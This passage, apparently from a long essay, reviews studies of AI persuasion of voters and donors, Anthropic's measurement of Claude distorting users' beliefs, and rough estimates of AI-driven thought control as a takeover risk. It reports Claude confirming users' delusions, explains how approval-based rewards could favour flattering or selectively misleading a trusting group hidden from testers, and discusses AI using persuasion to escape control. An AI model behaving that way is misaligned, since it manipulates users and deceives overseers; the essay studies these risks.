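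The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those that made more claims moved opinion further.

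This is less sinister than an AI that finds each person's weak spot, but it may be harder to match, since people can't learn to type 300 words in a second. The website may have exaggerated the gap a little, because it didn't let anyone paste in text and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A debater who could paste in prepared answers might have done better.

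### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments on what makes AI persuasive. In these experiments, 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with about the same size but different later training differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised manipulation.

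One of their methods resembles part of a control loop. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The system had a target that the user didn't choose, and it picked its actions by their expected effect. But it predicted the user's opinion instead of measuring it, and each conversation lasted at most ten turns, so the system couldn't shift the opinion back if the user changed it the next day.

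Greater persuasiveness tended to come with less accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

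The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than before. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that tries to produce 25 facts in ten minutes may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

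People were poor at noticing false claims, though. In the contest with the debaters, they were about as likely to feel lied to whether few or many of the persuader's claims were false. They also felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. The city reviewer in our earlier example would have had the same trouble with a briefing full of plausible errors.

Studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in two US studies that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little.

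### Voters and candidates

People may be easy to persuade about a policy they have never thought about, so a presidential election is a harder test. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans, each lasting three rounds of messages. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, which they say is larger than the average effect of political advertising.

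Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose her than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. In a similar experiment before Canada's 2025 election, the AI that argued for Mark Carney made people about 8 points more likely to choose him. In Poland, the effect for Rafał Trzaskowski was about 9 points. Opinions on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect in the US presidential race may have been smaller because few Americans had much left to learn about Trump or Harris.

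Here too, the AI was more persuasive when it could use facts. In Canada, people became 7.2 points more likely to vote for Pierre Poilievre after an ordinary conversation with the AI that supported him. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was only 2.5 points. In all three countries, the AIs arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every AI to stick to the facts.

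The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. Some were still persuaded. However, no rival AI argued the other side in the same conversation, as one might in a real campaign, and participants didn't have to choose talking to a chatbot about politics over other activities, such as watching television. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them.

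### Getting people to act

An AI that needs an official's signature may not need to change her beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation could get people to act. They had AI models ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered her name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

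Different instructions to the AI worked best for changing opinions and for getting petition signatures. Giving people information about the issue worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. A mixture of all the strategies worked best, although the others were almost as effective. The AI mostly changed the minds of people who disagreed with the petition, while most of the signatures it got came from people who already agreed.

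Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that changing minds and prompting action are separate processes. They compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two processes. But if they are right, an AI could achieve a great deal by finding people who are already inclined to do what it wants and asking them at a good moment. That would be ordinary persuasion and wouldn't require any power over what those people want.

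The last of the experiments with expert persuaders measured donations and had a similar result. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 2,888 participants talked to a canvasser, Claude or a control AI, and could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to Claude. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but very little was at stake, and people might be much more careful with their savings than with a bonus they had just received.

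Kobi Hackenburg helped lead all three British projects, and Rand worked on the largest of them and on the election experiments. The results are therefore consistent partly because overlapping teams used similar methods. Replications by unconnected groups would make the findings more convincing.

### How long it lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments kept between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions. About a third of the effect on preferences between Harris and Trump also remained after a month.

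The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with expert persuaders. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, ten months after the conversation for most of them. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

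These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by 60% every month, about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months, but about 15% remained. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

A shift of 2 points after ten months is far from lasting control, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, and many people talk to an AI every day. If each conversation moved someone 10 points and 40% of any shift survived until the next month, then with one conversation a month the shift would eventually settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 just before the next. After only one conversation, the shift would fall below half a point within four months.

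Even if the persuasive effect fades, an AI with regular access to people could renew it, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm by replacing lost heat, so fading doesn't rule out control. But the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, and people may tire of hearing the same case. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

### Relying on the answer

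None of these experiments measured dependence. To measure it, researchers would have to let people use an AI for some months, take it away, and compare their judgement with that of people who had never used it. They would also need to find out whether users noticed when the AI gave bad advice.

Gesnot describes a 2023 experiment on the second question. People who followed a biased AI's recommendations made the same mistakes as the AI, even when they knew its advice might be wrong. A warning didn't protect the voters either. This experiment is closer to the reviewer's problem than a conversation about politics is, because the advice changed how people judged, not just which side they took. But a single experiment, reported second-hand, can't show how common the effect is or how long it lasts once the advice stops.

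Gesnot also cites two studies relevant to the worry that people who use the same assistants may come to think alike. In one, stories written with AI help were more alike than stories people wrote alone. In the other, Indian authors who used suggestions from a Western language model began to write in a more Western style. Both studies concern how people wrote, which may or may not affect what they think.

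*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a 2026 paper on moral advice whose title describes people as deferring to AI, "but not blindly".

### What happens in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of AI distorting someone's judgement in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. Experiments with volunteers can't show how often this happens in daily life. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two colleagues worked elsewhere.

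They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Losing a skill counts only if she needed it to see the world accurately or act on what matters to her. Someone who has satellite navigation, for example, isn't disempowered merely because she can no longer steer by the stars.

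A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from none to severe. The larger model also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted taking the AI's advice.

| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
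|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several parts of life | 0.018% |

The most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs about reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

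In some of the worst cases, users who believed people were spying on them described everyday events, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Other users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its text almost word for word, and came back for the next message, though a few later said things like "it wasn't me".

These people had come close to losing their own judgement on the matter, and some treated Claude as a master whose permission they needed. Users usually brought the suspicion with them and built on it each time Claude agreed, and Claude wasn't steering them towards a belief that it or anyone else had picked. It might have confirmed the opposite suspicion if another user had brought it.

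The true rates could be higher or lower. Someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound. But the AI's ratings were usually, not always, within one level of a human's, and even a few errors can distort the rate of something rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The figures also count conversations, so they don't show how many people were affected.

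Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. The models may have changed, or the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

### Rewarding an AI for approval

Claude had no instruction to confirm anybody's delusions. Training on users' ratings may partly explain why it would, since, as we saw, those ratings can favour answers that agree with the user. Companies collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, and use its scores to reward the chatbot during training. They now use other training data too, but human feedback is still central.

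The reward depends on whether the user approves, not on how the AI won her approval. The AI could give her a better answer, flatter her by telling her what she already wants to hear, or manipulate her by changing what she wants to hear. Flattery and manipulation earn the same reward as an honest answer she likes equally well.

Training of this kind can also favour treating some users differently. Suppose an honest answer pleases 60% of users, whichever group they belong to. An answer that confirms the user's suspicions pleases 90% of a trusting group who make up 5% of users, but only 40% of everyone else. Confirming everybody's suspicions would please 42.5% of users overall, so training would discourage it. Confirming suspicions only for the trusting group, and answering everyone else honestly, would please 61.5%, slightly more than answering everyone honestly. A chatbot that could recognise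 the trusting group from the way they wrote would therefore earn a slightly higher reward by misleading them, while a tester from outside the group would see only honest answers.

The figures are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found two signs that the incentive is real. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave the more disempowering of two answers the higher score.

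Neither finding proves that training on approval made Claude behave this way. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users might simply like being told what to do. A company can also penalise flattery if it knows to look for it. The experiments in Britain give firmer evidence that rewarding a model's effect on people can increase that effect, since picking replies by their predicted effect on opinion made models more persuasive. It also unintentionally made the downloadable models slightly less accurate.

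Like the political chatbots, an approval-seeking chatbot would have a goal that the user didn't choose. But its goal would be her approval, so it would have little reason to favor one belief over another unless one made her easier to please.

### Using the same power to correct mistakes

AI can argue people out of beliefs as well as into them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 paper in *Science* that later persuasion studies build on, found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe in conspiracy theories. The follow-up ran for two months. The AI persuaded people with facts and evidence, the same approach that changed opinions on policy. Other research suggests that people learn as much about politics from talking to an AI as from searching the internet.

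These results suggest that AI's influence doesn't always weaken people's judgement. A person who gives up a false belief because of good evidence may be better able to resist the next false claim. But some of the same researchers reported in 2026 that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. The same method can correct a false belief or instil one, and the person using the AI may not be able to tell which is happening.

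Many people weren't moved far enough to change sides, even after a quarter of an hour with the most persuasive partner the researchers could find. Of those who opposed a policy before discussing it with an AI, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Everyone could end the conversation after two exchanges and was free to talk to someone else later.

To control people's thinking, an AI would have to move them toward a chosen belief without their resisting, and the change would have to last. The political chatbots were used to promote chosen views, but many people resisted and the effects mostly faded. Some of Claude's most dependent users had stopped resisting, but nobody had chosen what they would come to believe. None of these studies tested whether an AI could move dependent users toward a chosen belief. That would be hard to test ethically, because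 a successful experiment would leave participants believing something they hadn't chosen.

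## How much weight the scenario deserves among catastrophic risks

Nobody has shown that an AI can keep even one person believing something that it or its owner chose. The lack of a demonstration doesn't settle how much weight the scenario deserves, because people have to judge most catastrophic risks before they happen. The weight also depends on whether control of thought would be the catastrophe itself, a way of causing one, or something that made other catastrophes more likely.

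### The catastrophe, the means or a risk factor

If control of thought were the catastrophe itself, people would survive, perhaps in good health, but the AI would steer their beliefs and wishes toward targets they hadn't set. If humanity lost most of its potential for good as a result, this would be an existential catastrophe even though it killed nobody.

A superintelligent AI might take power by controlling the thoughts of only a few key people for a short time, and the result could still be extinction.

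A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being that catastrophe. Rafferty gives the example of conflict between great powers, which is unlikely to end humanity through conventional fighting but makes nuclear war more likely. Similarly, people who no longer checked what their AI assistants told them might ignore a true warning about an engineered virus. Influence well short of control would be enough for this. Rafferty says that reducing a risk factor can sometimes do more good than tackling the risk directly, for instance if the factor raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 90%.

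The opposite of a risk factor is a "security factor", which makes a catastrophe less likely. AI's influence might be one. Chatbots that can argue people out of conspiracy theories might also persuade voters to take a real danger seriously.

### Counting the same risk twice

An estimate of the chance that AI takes over already includes much of the risk that AI comes to control human thought. Adding a separate amount for control of thought would count that part of the risk twice.

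In an example with invented numbers, AI takes over in 100 of 1,000 possible futures, a risk of 10%. In 30 of those 100, it gains power by controlling what key people believe. In 20, it lets people live and controls their thoughts after the takeover. In 25, reliance on AI has weakened people's resistance before the takeover. The total risk is still 10%, because all of these futures are among the original 100. Adding 3%, 2% and 2.5% to the 10% would count them again and give 17.5%.

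Thought control adds to the combined risk only in futures that the estimate left out. If a human ruler used an obedient AI to control everyone's thoughts in 5 of the other 900 futures, the combined risk would be 10.5%. An estimate could also be too low because the person who made it never considered persuasion, in which case she should recalculate it rather than add a separate figure.

The ability to control thought also matters less than it appears to from the 30 futures in which AI used it to gain power. If the AI would have taken over by other means in 24 of them, making control of thought impossible would prevent only 6 takeovers.

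An estimate of loss of control may already include gradual dependence on AI, depending on how it defines the term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on active loss of control and discusses part of the passive kind separately, under risks to human autonomy. Adding a separate figure for gradual dependence would therefore count it twice under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

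### Five steps and two sets of numbers

To estimate the chance that an AI causes a catastrophe by controlling thought, we can break the scenario into five steps. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the percentages in each set gives the chance that all five steps happen. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Step | Sceptical | Worried | Worried ÷ sceptical |
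|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence this century | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| It, or its owner, pursues ends that people would reject | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| It has a channel through which it could control enough minds | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| It uses the channel to control them | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Nothing else had already settled the outcome | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| **All five** | **0.0025%** | **4.3%** | **about 1,700** |

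The sceptic's total is 1 in 40,000, and the worried person's is about 1 in 23. For comparison, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) gives a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for extinction through engineered disease. The sceptic would therefore rank control of thought somewhere near asteroids, and the worried person would rank it alongside engineered pandemics.

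The overall estimate depends least on whether anyone builds a superintelligence and most on whether something else had already settled the outcome, because the worried estimate for that question is eight times the sceptical one.

The sceptic's 5% is hard to defend, though. It rests on the argument that an AI able to control minds wouldn't need to, but the sceptic has already used that argument to justify giving only a 10% chance that the AI uses its channel. If an AI has made the effort to control people's minds, it probably needed to, and the outcome was probably still open. Raising the 5% to 50% makes the sceptical total 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

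The worried person's weakest estimate is the 60% chance of a channel for control. AI systems can already reach many people, and Bengio and colleagues put the number who use the leading ones each week at 700 million or more. But a channel for control would also have to move people reliably towards a target and keep them there, and in the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, most of the effect had disappeared after ten months. A superintelligence might do much better, but 60% is high for an ability nobody has observed. If we lower it to 6%, the worried person's total falls to 0.43%. With both changes, the two people's totals differ by a factor of about 17 instead of 1,700.

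Small errors also compound in a calculation like this. If each of the five numbers is a fifth too low, their product is only about a third of what it should be, because 0.8<sup>5</sup> is about 0.33. And the steps describe only one route to catastrophe, so the calculation leaves out all others.

In particular, they leave out AI's influence as a risk factor for other catastrophes, and that influence requires neither a superintelligence nor bad intentions. Suppose all other catastrophes together have a 10% chance of happening this century, and reliance on AI makes them a twentieth more likely. That adds half a percentage point, slightly more than the revised worried total. If AI instead made people better informed and catastrophes a twentieth less likely, the risk would fall by the same amount, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

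### Rafferty's estimate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance that an AI will gain control of human thought. The closest published figures concern human dictators.

Rafferty argues in a journal article that brain interfaces could make dictatorships permanent, but the article gives no probability. An earlier online version includes a lower and a higher estimate of the probability over the next 100 years.

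| Step | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable brain interfaces exist and are popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **0.85%** | **5.4%** |

The online version rounds the lower total up to 1% and compares it with Ord's figure of about 0.1% for existential catastrophe through nuclear war. It claims high confidence only that its estimates are right to within a factor of 100, which for the lower total means a range from 0.0085% to 85%. It also says that if its figures were 100 times too high, there would be a reasonable case for ignoring the risk.

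The 70% chance of suitable interfaces comes partly from a comparison with AI. The online version assumes that such interfaces are more likely to arrive this century than artificial general intelligence, which it gives a 50% chance by 2100, based on a 2011 survey. AI has since advanced much faster than implants. Rafferty also cites a survey in which 86% of interface researchers expected devices for healthy people to reach the market soon. Simple headbands have done so, but they are too limited to support a dictatorship.

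The calculation also assumes that the ruler is human. An AI might be better able than a dictator to take over interfaces that people already had, but it would have to do so first, so we can't tell whether the figure would be higher or lower for an AI.

### Caplan's 5%, and a lower figure

The online version used an estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan as its baseline for the risk of lasting totalitarianism without brain interfaces. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, which is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. The online version concluded that interfaces would almost double the risk, even on its lower figures.

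This comparison has three problems. Caplan called the 5% a guess. Nothing suggests that the danger is the same in every century, and Rafferty expects it to grow. Caplan had already named brain scanning as something that could help dictators stay in power, so the 5% includes some of the danger that the online version was meant to measure separately.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide for people choosing careers that address global problems, reports that Caplan lowers his overall estimate of 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Caplan's estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely he thinks countries are to merge.

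Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state survives only if each leader's successor remains committed to it, and that while free countries exist, the state has to expose possible successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. Rafferty thinks brain interfaces could keep successors loyal anyway. If so, even a world of many countries would be much less safe than Caplan's 0.1% estimate suggests.

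80,000 Hours also makes its own rough estimate for the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make it possible for a ruler to stay in power indefinitely, a 25% chance that someone will try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If AI weakened that resistance and raised the chance of success to 20%, the total would be 1.25%.

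### What two reviews of the dangers include

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins review the possible causes of human extinction, from asteroids and volcanoes to disease, nuclear war and physics experiments. They include three ways AI could lead to disaster: more powerful warfare or military escalation, faster development of other dangerous technologies, and loss of control over an AI more capable than people. Control of human thought isn't on the list, but the review deliberately leaves out disasters that people would survive, so the omission doesn't mean that they considered the idea and rejected it. An AI that used persuasion to escape control would come under loss of control.

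In a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or an equally bad outcome, depending on how the question was worded. Some respondents may have counted permanent control of thought as equally bad, but the figures don't show how many did or what probability they gave it.

Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own for loss of control. They say some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. In their account, active loss of control requires an AI that has the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and the opportunity to do so. They list seven abilities, including persuasion, deception and self-replication. Personalised conversations with users can provide the opportunity to use them.

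The same report covers deliberate manipulation by people under malicious use, and human autonomy under effects on society as a whole. Control of thought could involve all of these, so a reader who looked only at loss of control would miss part of it. One kind of influence can also lead to another. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. An AI could gain freedom this way without ever trying to persuade anyone to grant it.

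### Comparing it with extinction

Extinction is permanent and leaves nobody to repair the damage, whereas an AI's control of human thought might end. Its harm would depend on how long it lasted and what it did to people.

80,000 Hours considers a totalitarian regime lasting centuries or millennia to be at least as bad as extinction, because it would trap millions or billions of people in a terrible situation. But an AI that controlled people's thoughts might have no reason to make them miserable. If they were healthy and content, the main harm would be their loss of self-direction, and people disagree about how much that matters. Someone who thought this outcome was half as bad as extinction would give a 0.4% chance of it the same weight as a 0.2% chance of extinction.

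In a passage quoted in an older version of the 80,000 Hours guide, Ord says a catastrophe counts as existential if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a worthy future, even if it doesn't last forever. If people regained control of their thoughts after 200 years and still had those chances, Ord would call the period a "dark age". If the AI controlled their thoughts until something else wiped them out, its takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

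Control would also have to keep working. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. Even odds of lasting a thousand years would require an annual chance of failure below 0.07%. No totalitarian regime has lasted anywhere near that long. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Soviet regime lasted less than a century. But the current version of the 80,000 Hours guide points out that an AI could outlive the dictator who gave it its goals, make copies of itself and use error-correcting software to keep those goals from changing.

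People who know what they have lost may try to get it back. According to the older 80,000 Hours guide, Caplan thinks news of freer countries helped soften totalitarian regimes, but people whose thoughts a government controlled could hear such news and still prefer what they had.

Ord distinguishes lasting dystopias partly by whether the people in them want them. In the most familiar kind, a government imposes its rule on people who would reject it. Control of thought could lead those people to defend the regime rather than resist it, making it less likely to fail in any given year.

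Someone who escaped the AI's influence might still notice the change, though, and old books and laws would show what people used to value. She might struggle to convince everyone else if they relied on the AI to explain those records. In this respect control of thought is less final than extinction, but it could become harder to reverse as the people who remembered another life died.

### Safeguards against implants

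Rafferty suggests banning brain interfaces for healthy people, limiting the data they collect, or making them socially unacceptable. International treaties have established similar norms against landmines and chemical weapons. Rafferty expects social disapproval to work better than privacy laws, which tend to lag behind technology. But countries often abandon protections during a crisis.

Rafferty also thinks it would be hard to keep interfaces away from oppressive governments. Countries can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling materials such as enriched uranium, but brain interfaces don't require any material that rare. If companies sold them to the public, a foreign government could buy one and copy it.

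Companies could instead develop good non-surgical devices that mainly read brain activity. If people were satisfied with these, fewer might want implants that could change brain activity. Rafferty admits that the devices might instead make people want more powerful ones. Even a device that only reads brain activity could help an AI persuade the wearer through a screen.

A switch would help only if the user were willing to use it, and someone who depended on the device, or whose wishes it had changed, might not be. Leaving out the parts needed for stimulation would be safer, because a software update can't add electrodes or a power supply.

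If a dictator had already implanted devices in the population, rebels might disable them with a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse. Rafferty thinks interfaces will remain vulnerable to pulses because metal shielding takes up space and would block the interfaces' communication signals. This may be too confident, since a stimulator running a stored program wouldn't need a constant connection. A pulse would also damage other electronics nearby, including implants that patients needed. Switching off a device wouldn't necessarily undo beliefs or habits people had formed while it was on.

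Preventing every country from using such technology might require strong international institutions, which could also be dangerous. Caplan warns that governments might create a world state to protect humanity from catastrophe and so make global totalitarianism easier. 80,000 Hours accepts this danger but thinks the world may need international enforcement anyway, and it doesn't know how to weigh the two risks against each other.

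### Laws on brain data and manipulation

Laws on "neurorights" mostly concern devices and brain data, a limit that Saracini objected to. She describes Chile, whose Supreme Court has ruled on the protection of brain activity, as the most prominent southern country in the debate. Protecting brain data could make it harder to build a device that learned what a person believed, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from learning this by asking.

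UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology is mainly about devices too. It can influence national laws, but it isn't a binding treaty.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering persuasion. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers such systems whether they work through an implant, a screen or a voice. It already applies and is separate from Article 14's rules on human oversight.

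| Safeguard | Covers implants | Covers language and screens |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on non-medical brain interfaces | Yes | No |
| Devices that can only read | Yes, against changing brain activity | No |
| A switch the user controls | Yes | Partly, because she can close an app but may depend on it |
| Neurorights and brain-data laws | Yes | Mostly no |
| UNESCO's 2025 recommendation | Yes | Mostly no |
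| EU ban on manipulative AI | Yes, if an AI system does the manipulating | Yes |

The EU ban doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, although a government that wanted to control its people might well use such a system. The ban might also not cover an assistant that changed someone's opinions over several years with accurate but selective arguments, because no single conversation would do her significant harm and she might not regard the overall change as harmful.

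Saracini proposes a broader legal right to "cognitive sovereignty", which would give people control over their own mental processes and the information around them. It would cover influence through language as well as through implants. But a court would need to distinguish unlawful influence from ordinary teaching, advertising and argument, and her paper doesn't explain how.

No law would restrain an AI that had already escaped human control, or a dictator who could ignore the courts. Laws are more useful earlier, when companies are deciding what to build. For example, a law could require companies to get users' consent before choosing an AI's replies by their predicted effect on those users' opinions, the method used in the British experiments. Regulators could check for this method by examining how a company trained and ran its model, without having to prove that any particular user had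 lost control of her thoughts.
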